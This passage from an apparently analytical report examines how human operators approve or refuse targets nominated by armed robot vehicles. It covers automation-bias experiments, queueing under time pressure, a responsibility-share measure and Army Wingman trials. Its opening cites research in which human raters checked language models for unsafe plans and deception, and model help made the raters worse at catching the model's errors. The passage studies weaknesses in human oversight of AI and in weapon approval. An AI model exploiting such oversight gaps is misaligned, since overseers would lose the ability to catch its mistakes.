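The correlation between the two sets of errors in that example is about 0.38 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect match). Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a similar correlation, 0.41, between people and language models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They gave 3,957 text-based tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans or deception, to 416 paid raters and two models, and took the majority view of three raters on each task. People and models scored about the same overall, but on 12.7 per cent of tasks the people were right and one of the models, Sonnet, was wrong, so a human check could have caught many of the model's errors.

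Raters were much less accurate on the tasks a model got wrong when they had that model's help. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the tasks Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, while their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. With a second kind of help, from the Gemini model, overall accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy fell by a similar amount where Gemini was wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, and judging text is very different from judging a thermal image. Scoring an armed UGV's operator only on overall accuracy could still hide a problem, because that accuracy can rise while the operator catches fewer of the software's mistakes.

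In forecasting, too, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and language models' errors are correlated, and that prompting the models to disagree with people did not reliably remove the correlation.

The evidence from image classification is more encouraging. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen standard image classifiers with human observers and found that the classifiers tended to get the same images wrong, even more than people did. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machines' mistakes resemble other machines' mistakes more than people's, and that a person and a machine together clearly outperformed two machines. A second recogniser may therefore be a worse check than a person.

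Those experiments don't settle the matter for a robot, whose operator often sees only the same images as the software, including any smoke that obscures them. Operators' behaviour can also lead to shared errors. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sought a machine's help more often on hard tasks and deferred to it more, and the software is also most likely to be wrong on hard images. When errors are shared, following the threshold rule above is a mistake, since an operator who lowers the threshold because of the software's nomination and then judges the same image counts the same evidence twice.

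### Speed, accuracy and the queue

People who decide faster generally make more mistakes, because they stop gathering evidence sooner. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) contains a simple model of checking in which each extra inspection step adds the same amount of evidence. Leaving aside what the checker already knew or gets from a machine, the checker's sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of steps, so looking four times as long doubles it.

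The careful operator in the 1,000-object example has a d′ of about 2.5, and the hurried one about 1.4. Under the square-root rule, that drop corresponds to cutting a 5-second look to about 1.6 seconds. The rule probably underestimates how much accuracy hurried operators lose, because they still need time to find the man on the screen and press the button. Experiments would have to measure the loss in real operators.

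A hurried operator can still choose which error to make more often. If the operator raised the threshold for approval until only 20 per cent of false nominations got through, wrong engagements would fall to 22 per cent of the total. But the operator would then approve only 71 per cent of correct nominations, and the robot would hold fire on 26 of the 90 real targets it had found. An army can order its operators to refuse when in doubt, but if they are short of time, people on its own side may be harmed as a result.

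Time pressure can also come from a growing backlog. If the 180 nominations arrive evenly over 15 minutes, one arrives every 5 seconds. An operator who takes 6 seconds over each decision falls behind by one nomination every 30 seconds, and after 15 minutes has 30 waiting.

If nominations arrive every 5 seconds and the operator takes 6 seconds to decide on each, every nomination waits one second longer than the one before it. If targets stay in view for 10 seconds after nomination, the operator answers the first five in time. The sixth arrives after 25 seconds, waits 5 seconds and takes 6 to decide, so the answer comes one second too late. The delay keeps growing unless the software discards old nominations or the operator speeds up.

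An operator who reviews nominations faster than they arrive on average can still fall behind, because real nominations come in bunches. If nominations arrive at random, averaging one every 5 seconds, and the operator takes exactly 4 seconds over each, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 8 seconds before the operator looks at one. Waits would be longer if a patrol of six men came round a corner together.

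Stricter software gives the operator fewer nominations to check. Set to nominate 2 per cent of harmless objects, the software in the example would nominate only about 69 per cent of targets, but it would make 88 nominations, or one every ten seconds, instead of 180. The operator would then have time to be careful, and about 5 per cent of engagements would be wrong. However, 34 out of 100 targets would be left alone, compared with about 15 for a careful operator with the less strict setting. Whoever sets the software's confidence level should therefore know that it also determines the operator's workload.

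### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a number for how much the human contributes to what a human-machine system does. They built it on entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with several possible results, each with probability p,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

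A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a result that is certain in advance has 0. The human's share is then

share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Y is the software's classification of an object and Z is whether the weapon engages it. The denominator is how uncertain an observer would be about the engagement without knowing the software's output. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows that output, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. The human's share is 0 if the operator approves every nomination and 1 if the operator's choices are unrelated to the software's output. In the 1,000-object example, the careful operator's share is 37 per cent and the hurried operator's is 24 per cent.

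Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that finds and classifies targets automatically but needs a person to authorise each engagement. They assumed that the person knows the machine's record, uses it perfectly, and looks at different evidence from the machine's (optical instead of electromagnetic, for example). In their model, the person can also order fire on something the machine has classed as harmless, which an operator who only approves or rejects the machine's nominations can't do.

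The human's share depends mainly on whether the human or the machine is better at telling targets apart. It falls below 20 per cent once the machine's d′ is more than double the human's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. If both are equally good, the share is between 40 and 60 per cent when they are accurate and between 60 and 80 per cent when they aren't. A person whose priorities differ greatly from those built into the machine should rely on it less, which raises the human's share even when the machine has the higher d′. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

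Such a low share can be the result of good sense. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory where an alert tells an operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for washing. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state from memory with 90 per cent accuracy. Because false alerts are so rare, an operator with that accuracy who thinks the tank is still full after an alert will be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Washing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and a needless inspection costs 750. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share is zero.

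That conclusion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the sensor. With the dairy's probabilities, a doubtful operator should go and look if a wrong wash costs more than about 440 times as much as a needless inspection. At the dairy, it costs less than 7 times as much. An army that considers killing a farmer far worse than a few seconds' delay could want its operators to act on their doubts even when the software is nearly always right.

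Douer and Meyer also found that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control can give the same share, because the person receives the same information in both. They acknowledge that this result comes from leaving time out of the model. In the model, staying silent and pressing a button are equally easy, so it doesn't capture how the two kinds of control differ when an operator is out of contact or still working through the queue.

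### What people did in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played factory inspectors. Each student judged whether rectangles were "long" (defective) or "short" (intact), while a red or green light showed a machine's advice. The experimenters made some students weak judges and others strong ones by controlling how much the lengths of the two types overlapped. Every student completed 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and the analysis used only the last 50 with each.

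| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible d′ together | Achieved d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted the order correctly and was close in most cases. It failed badly for weak students with a strong machine, who should have left nearly everything to the machine but kept almost half the influence. They overrated their own eyesight, and their extra influence lowered their d′ to 2.0, from the 2.3 they would have reached by simply obeying the light.

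This is the opposite of automation bias, and it would be rash to expect it from a gunner under fire. The students had 30 seconds to look at each rectangle, learned after every trial whether they had been right, and lost only a point or two for an error. Still, the experiment shows that a real person's share can be several times what the model predicts, so an army can't calculate its operators' influence from the quality of its software alone.

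### Influence is not the same as good judgement or blame

The share measures an operator's influence, whether or not that influence reduces the proportion of wrong engagements. Suppose an operator decides each of the 180 nominations by tossing a coin. The robot then shoots about 45 targets and 45 other objects, so half of all engagements are wrong, the same proportion as with no check at all. The coin-tosser's share is 41 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the careful operator, so a tester who reported only the share would rank the coin-tosser higher. The share is therefore meaningful only alongside the two error rates.

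A more serious objection is that a statistical share is neither moral nor legal responsibility. An operator who approves everything has a share of zero, but could have refused each time, and a refusal would have kept the man in the lane alive. That power to refuse is a large part of why people hold someone responsible. According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, judgements of responsibility may reflect authority, duties, foreseeable consequences and chances to prevent the error, among other things. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, tested such judgements on simulated semi-autonomous driving. Their participants considered how unexpected an action was, what would have happened otherwise, and how much each party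 had actually contributed.

Douer and Meyer accept the distinction and claim to measure only causal responsibility. They worry about blame that ignores it. At the dairy, Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the man had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor and the finance and quality managers held him fully responsible, partly because he hadn't consulted his supervisor. Five employees are too few to generalise from, but a board of inquiry could plausibly treat a UGV operator the same way.

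The entropy share is an average over many decisions, so an inquiry into one shooting couldn't use it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, suggest two substitutes. The first compares what a rational operator would have believed given all the evidence with what they would have believed given only the machine's information or only their own. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the operator could know at the time. Both require a record of what was on the screen, and the second also requires someone to put values on the possible outcomes.

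### Inputs that only trials can supply

Testers can use the arithmetic to rank designs and find bad assumptions, but the accuracy of the results depends on the rates they put in. The most important is the rate at which operators approve false nominations from the actual software and cameras, in the kind of place where the robot will work. Testers cannot calculate this rate from separate tests of the operator and the software, because the two share some errors. They also need to measure how often operators refuse correct nominations, and how both rates change as the time for each decision shrinks. To model the queue, they need the spread of decision times and the pattern in which nominations arrive, since averages don't show when nominations bunch together.

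The proportion of targets among all the objects in view has to come from knowledge of the places where the robot will be used, because the organisers of a trial choose the proportion themselves. Somebody in authority has to decide how many fighters the army would let go to avoid shooting one farmer, because no trial can supply that ratio.

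## Laboratory experiments on approving force under time pressure

Researchers have to watch people decide to learn how often operators approve false nominations, and a laboratory is the cheapest place to do that. In a typical experiment, someone judges a possible target, gets a machine's assessment of it and then gives a final answer. Nobody in the experiments below controlled an armed UGV. Most participants were civilians or cadets at a screen, so their error rates don't carry over directly to a gunner.

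Psychologists look for both automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice, and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting that advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias can make an operator approve firing on a farmer because the software flagged him as a target (an error of commission), or overlook a fighter because the software flagged nobody (an error of omission). Nearly all of these experiments measure only errors of commission.

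### A robot that guessed

The experiment closest to a decision to kill is a simulated drone strike. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports running it with 135 people at a university and then 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. Half the pictures carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

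The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, but its advice was random. It agreed with them in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, people at the university changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and people online 67.3 per cent of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed it. Disagreement cut accuracy from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent at the university and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, where it fell below the 50 per cent expected by chance. People also reversed their decision about the missile in more than 60 per cent of disagreements.

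The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, people changed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. The text-box result is more useful for an armed UGV because a text box looks more like a gunner's screen.

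When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement contained no information. People who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident to begin with, and at the university, switching did not make them more confident. If an army asks operators how confident they are after they have seen the software's nomination, their answers may therefore partly reflect that nomination.

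Participants were more likely to keep a correct first answer than a wrong one, and less likely to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". A UGV's nomination always favours firing, so the overall reversal rates may overstate how often it would change an operator's mind.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, but they had little chance to do so in 12 trials, and they never found out who had been right. If their errors were unrelated, a participant who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a 90-per-cent-accurate adviser on about 4 trials in 12. The guessing robot disagreed on 6, and the accurate adviser would disagree at least that often by chance about one time in six.

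The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Deferring to the robot is sensible for someone who believes that, but the belief is mistaken. Gunners could easily make the same mistake, because they may never learn whether the man in the lane was a farmer, which leaves them little besides the software's reputation to judge it by.

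The task was very different from a real engagement. It tested memory for a symbol that had disappeared by the time the robot gave its advice, so participants could not check the advice. The results show how people decide when they are unsure, but they don't show the effect of time pressure on the decision, because participants saw the pictures only briefly but had unlimited time to decide.

### One aircraft task, given to the public and to cadets

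In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, using a task with an answer that people could often check. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

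Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits. That may be right, but switching includes accepting good advice as well as bad, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show better judgement.

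Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

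Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time, even with a guide to check it against, and the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. Differences in skill could also explain it. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for part of this, but five rounds are a crude test of skill. The cadets also answered three years after the public, so they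 had had more time to see chatbots make mistakes.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser's testing was described as "extensive" as when the adviser was described as still being tested, while the young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it did not help the cadets. It might help them with a real weapon, provided the description was accurate.

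Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45 per cent of rounds. This figure for algorithm aversion is probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis has 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

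These results, at 8 to 18 per cent, are far below Holbrook's 58 to 67 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the trials in which the robot disagreed. The bigger reason is probably that people could check the aircraft but not the vanished symbol. A UGV operator with clear live video can look again for the rifle, but one with a single cropped image taken through smoke has almost nothing to check.

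### Taking directions to shoot, and advice on whom to save

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people who received spoken directions to fire or hold fire. Ten were students at the University of Virginia, five of them training to be officers, and four were serving soldiers. An Army plan to shrink tank crews motivated the study, but each participant worked alone, using a mouse to click on targets in a slide show. Each made 54 decisions about armed robots and drones, with up to 20 seconds for each decision. A person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice took turns giving directions, which participants knew might be wrong.

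Participants identified the enemy correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, but made the right decision about firing only 93 to 97 per cent of the time. All four soldiers said aloud that they recognised when not to shoot, yet some fired anyway. One correctly identified a soldier as an enemy and fired, although the soldier was unarmed. Testers who measure only target recognition would miss such errors.

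The students mostly ignored the directions and used their own judgement, while the soldiers and trainee officers listened to the whole command before acting. Training helped in at least one scenario. When the technology directed participants to fire a heavy machine gun with friendly troops within 1,000 metres, those with training recognised the danger and held fire.

This was a small class project and can't support an estimate of how often soldiers obey a machine. Everyone answered within 20 seconds, so the time limit put little pressure on them. A computer fault also mixed up the recorded times. Camacho and colleagues report in one place that the robot's directions produced the lowest workload score and in another that they produced the highest.

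In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 military cadets worked through command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five options in a written dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

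The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake. Tossell and colleagues also had no control group of cadets who answered twice without advice, so some might have changed their answers anyway. And making a written choice about millions of deaths is very different from looking at one man for a few seconds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the West Point cadets, who resisted bad advice about wing shapes, would also resist it on questions where they have nothing to check.

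### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Some of the research closest to a soldier's decision to shoot is also among the oldest. Because of friendly fire, several armies developed a device for rifles that sends a signal to transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. A reply identifies a friend, but if there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

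Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable such a system is. Participants in a computer simulation decided whether to shoot. Some were told the system's reliability, and others had to work it out. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed.

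Suppose that a silent figure is an enemy nine times in ten in one valley and six times in ten in another. The odds that the figure is an enemy are then 9 to 1 in the first valley and 1.5 to 1 in the second. By the threshold rule in the previous section, a soldier in the second valley should require visual evidence six times as strong before firing. A soldier who doesn't know these rates can only make that adjustment by trial and error, which would mean killing friendly troops by mistake.

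How a screen shows an aid's reliability also affects how well people use it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments from a Canadian defence project on aids for telling friends from enemies. Users' trust often didn't match the aid's reliability, but that trust still guided how they used the aid. In the third experiment, people identified friends and enemies more accurately when a symbol on the display visibly degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed its identification and reliability together rather than separately.

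In a target-detection task with 41 participants, Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people were more willing to follow an aid presented as an expert when it expressed high confidence. Showing an aid's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. A transponder's record of replies and silences is fairly simple, but a UGV's recogniser may be right 95 times in 100 on an open road and far less often in a smoky village. If the display still read "95 per cent" in the village, the operator would trust the recogniser too much.

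### Does hurry make people rely on the machine more?

Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects people's reliance on automation. *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time to search images for targets. Because the aid was good, depending on it also improved their performance.

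Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did not find a general increase of this kind. Their participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to look for dangerous items in luggage X-rays. When the aid's advice came before the X-ray, the shorter time made people less accurate with or without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time made only people without an aid less accurate. People with a very reliable aid still tended to do worse than the aid would have done alone.

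Several differences between the tasks could explain the conflict, though nobody has tested them against each other. The simplest is how much of the task people can still do in the shorter time. Someone with two seconds for a ten-second search may have only the aid's answer to go on, while someone who can still look over most of a suitcase in 4.5 seconds has an opinion of their own and may stick to it. The gap in ability between the person and the aid also matters, because someone who becomes less accurate under time pressure should give more weight to an aid that doesn't.

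Reading the advice also takes time, so people who see it first have less time to inspect the image than people who see it afterwards, who can use the whole period. Some people under pressure may ignore the aid to have one less thing to deal with.

Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour depending on whether they measure reliance by agreement or by changed answers. Suppose a person and an aid are each right 90 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, with unrelated errors. Their initial answers match in 82 per cent of cases. If hurry lowers the person's accuracy to 70 per cent, they match in only 66 per cent, which could look like a fall in reliance. But initial disagreements have risen from 18 to 34 per cent of cases, so a count of changed answers could show a rise, even if the person gives way in the same proportion of disagreements as before.

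The experiments on simulated military decisions don't resolve the conflict, as the time limits in the table show.

| Experiment | Participants | Time limit | Advice | Could people check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 at a university, 423 online | None on the decision | Random | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | Right or wrong at random | In the easier rounds |
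| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | Right or wrong at random | In the easier rounds |
| Camacho and colleagues | 14 students and soldiers | 20 seconds, which everyone met | Sometimes wrong | Yes, from the scene |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in the harder rounds, by about three and a half percentage points. But those rounds both gave people less time and obscured the aircraft more, so either change could explain the increase.

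Approving fire from an armed UGV most resembles the luggage experiment in which advice came first, because the system's nomination brings the man to the operator's attention. If that result holds for gunners, hurrying them will make them less accurate, and a good recogniser won't make up for it. But one pair of experiments with luggage is weak evidence about gunners.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

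In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Nobody would buy a recogniser with that error rate. A good one might be wrong in one nomination out of fifty, and there is reason to think operators would catch a smaller share of its errors than participants caught in the experiments.

Some of the evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner. For an operator whose software is nearly always right, the usual answer is "approve", and the rare case is one where the software has mistaken a farmer for a target.

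Research on automated aids has produced similar results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People have a reason to keep checking an aid if it sometimes performs poorly.

Better software can reduce wrong approvals even if it makes the operator less watchful. Suppose 10 in 100 nominations are false and the operator catches 80 per cent of them, which leaves 2 wrong approvals. With better software, only 2 in 100 are false, but a less watchful operator catches 40 per cent of them, which leaves 1.2. Fewer people die by mistake, although the human check is half as effective. The danger is that an army measures the 80 per cent catch rate in a trial with many false nominations and then assumes the same rate for the better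 software.

Experimenters make false nominations common so that each operator sees enough of them in a short session. If one nomination in fifty were false, an operator would have to judge 1,000 nominations to see 20 false ones. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly three hours without a break, and by then fatigue would also affect the results.

### What reduces the bias, and what can make it worse

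Explaining the machine's reasons to people can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people had AI help with judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in warning that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

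Suppose the software on a gunner's screen draws a box round the long object in a man's hands and labels it "rifle". This saves the operator time in finding the object, but it also primes them to see a rifle. An explanation would be more useful if it helped the operator notice when the software was wrong, for example by showing that the object's lower end was out of view.

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can rely on the machine's advice. Designers can delay the advice or show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures like these reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. Holbrook's team suggests that the same might work for decisions to kill, but didn't test it.

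A person planning lunch has time to pause, but a compulsory 2-second pause in the village lane would use up 40 per cent of the operator's 5 seconds. The pause might still be worthwhile if the operator spent it looking at the man instead of the label, but it could use up most of the approval window when a fast car is approaching a checkpoint.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice has had mixed results. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, the aid protected people from the effects of hurry only when they inspected the image first. Holbrook's participants also chose an answer before the robot spoke, but most of them still deferred to it. Deciding first seems to help less when people have nothing to go back and check.

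This remedy is also hard to apply to a UGV, because an operator who sees a man on the screen already knows that the software has nominated him. The designers could hide the label and the confidence score until the operator had answered "armed" or "unarmed", but they couldn't hide the nomination itself. They could mix in harmless people whom the software had not nominated, but checking them would take time that the operator might need for a real attacker.

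Adding a second adviser may not solve the problem either. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*). Participants often failed to use good advice from either.

Taking away an AI aid may not immediately restore an operator's own judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error after the help stopped, and extended it to ambiguous images. An army that switches off a faulty recogniser may therefore still have operators who repeat its errors. Testers who want to know how well operators perform without the software should measure this before the operators use it.

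### Volunteers with nothing at stake

One objection to much of this evidence is that online volunteers lose nothing by killing imaginary civilians and have never learned to identify targets. Holbrook and colleagues' participants said they took the task seriously, and their reluctance to change a "civilian" to an "enemy" supports them, but they didn't have to answer for a real death.

Kahn and colleagues provide the best evidence that training matters. Their cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If training explains the difference, error rates from untrained volunteers overestimate how often soldiers would err in a job they know.

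The lack of real stakes could bias the results in either direction. Fear of killing the wrong person might make a gunner check more carefully. It might also make the gunner rely more on the machine because that feels safer or easier to defend afterwards. Pearson et al. (2016) describe a 40-person experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied on automation more when the risk was higher. But Pearson et al. doubt the result because the human adviser may have been inconsistent and the sample was small.

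Cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for the people who would approve a UGV's shots. The cadets were young, volunteered through a course that gave them a few bonus points, and did the task in about twelve minutes. The person giving approval in the field may be an enlisted soldier ten hours into a shift, with a radio going and a friend at the checkpoint. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

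Neither the online volunteers' two-thirds rate of giving way to bad advice nor the cadets' 8 per cent can be assumed to hold for soldiers. The cadets were under no threat and had a guide to the right answer. None of these military experiments isolated the effect of shorter decision times on trained operators' errors.

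## Soldier trials in simulators and on live-fire ranges

The US Army has run trials with experienced crews, real vehicles and live ammunition, all of which the laboratory experiments lacked. Some of the most detailed published results come from Wingman, the unmanned Humvee with a machine gun, and from a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson in Colorado. Both relied on gunnery exercises, which measure how quickly a crew hits its targets. The results show how long the steps around an approval take and what interferes with them, but are much weaker evidence on whether a crew would refuse to fire on the wrong person.

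### Wingman's crews and their simulator

In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines took Wingman to a live-fire range at Fort Benning, Georgia. They were the first service members to operate it, according to *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019). Each crew of five sat in a second Humvee. An engineer drove, and the other four were the commander, the robot's driver, the robot's gunner, and the operator of a long-range sensor, who found targets and measured their distance with a laser. The commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger. Either could therefore prevent a shot, a safeguard that a robot with a single operator doesn't have.

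The crews were unusually experienced. The marines taught machine-gun tactics and had all deployed on combat operations. The soldiers were cavalry scouts from a brigade that runs training courses, and all had qualified at an earlier stage of Army gunnery.

Before going to the range, the crews practised on a simulator that runs the robot's own driving, targeting and display software in a virtual landscape, so faults in that software can be found before live fire. *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) describes a serious fault from a test that June. While the gunner was targeting one object, the commander edited the map symbol for another. The software treated the edit as an order to aim at the second object, and the gun swung during firing. In the village lane, a commander who edited the farmer's symbol to mark him as friendly could have turned the gun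 on him.

Shortly before that test, the engineers had removed a step that resembled an approval. Previously, when the commander assigned a target, the gunner accepted or rejected it, and the gun swung towards the target only after the gunner accepted. Without this step, the gunner could still decline to pull the trigger. The display software logs every button press with a time stamp, so it would have recorded a rejection. But if a gunner doesn't fire, testers can't tell from the button presses whether the gunner refused, hesitated or never saw the target.

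Testers also had trouble working out the order of events, because different parts of the system used separate clocks. The displays recorded button presses in one file, and the driving software recorded weapon data in another. If two clocks differ by a second, a shot fired half a second before the order to fire can be recorded as coming half a second after it. Schaefer and colleagues planned to synchronise the clocks.

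Another problem was keeping track of which target an order referred to. If a commander orders fire on "number one" just as a new target takes that number, the gunner may shoot at someone the commander has never looked at. An early version of the gunner's screen numbered the targets and always gave number one to the newest. Gunners could easily lose track of the target they were supposed to engage, so the engineers dropped the feature. In October, the commanders had a similar complaint about their own list of threats, which changed order during an engagement.

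### How evaluators score an engagement

The Army trains vehicle crews through a series of exercises called gunnery tables. In Table VI, the final qualification, crews fire at stationary and moving targets, in daylight and in poor visibility, both on the attack and in defense. Wingman's evaluators used the version for crewed vehicles with remote weapon stations.

In each engagement, evaluators expose one or more targets for 50 seconds. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain how the evaluators turn what happens next into a score. They note how long the crew took to destroy each target, then subtract an allowance that depends on the kind of vehicle, the target and the range. If the vehicle was defending, they also subtract time for its covered position:

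engagement time = kill time − allowance − time in cover

They look up the points for that time, up to 100 for each target, and average them over all the targets. Finally, they subtract penalties:

engagement score = (total points ÷ number of targets) − penalties

A crew loses 5 points for failing at a basic crew task and 30 for breaking a basic safety rule. It scores zero if it disregards the announced conditions, and extremely hazardous conduct disqualifies it immediately. To qualify, the crew needs at least 70 points on every target and at least 70 for the engagement as a whole.

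This method has a built-in bias towards firing. Suppose one crew shoots at everything that appears and destroys each target in 8 seconds, while a more careful crew looks longer and takes 14. If every target is an enemy, both crews make the right decision every time, but the first gets the higher score. If one figure in five is instead a farmer, the first crew shoots all the farmers and the second shoots none, and evaluators could not have predicted this from the earlier scores.

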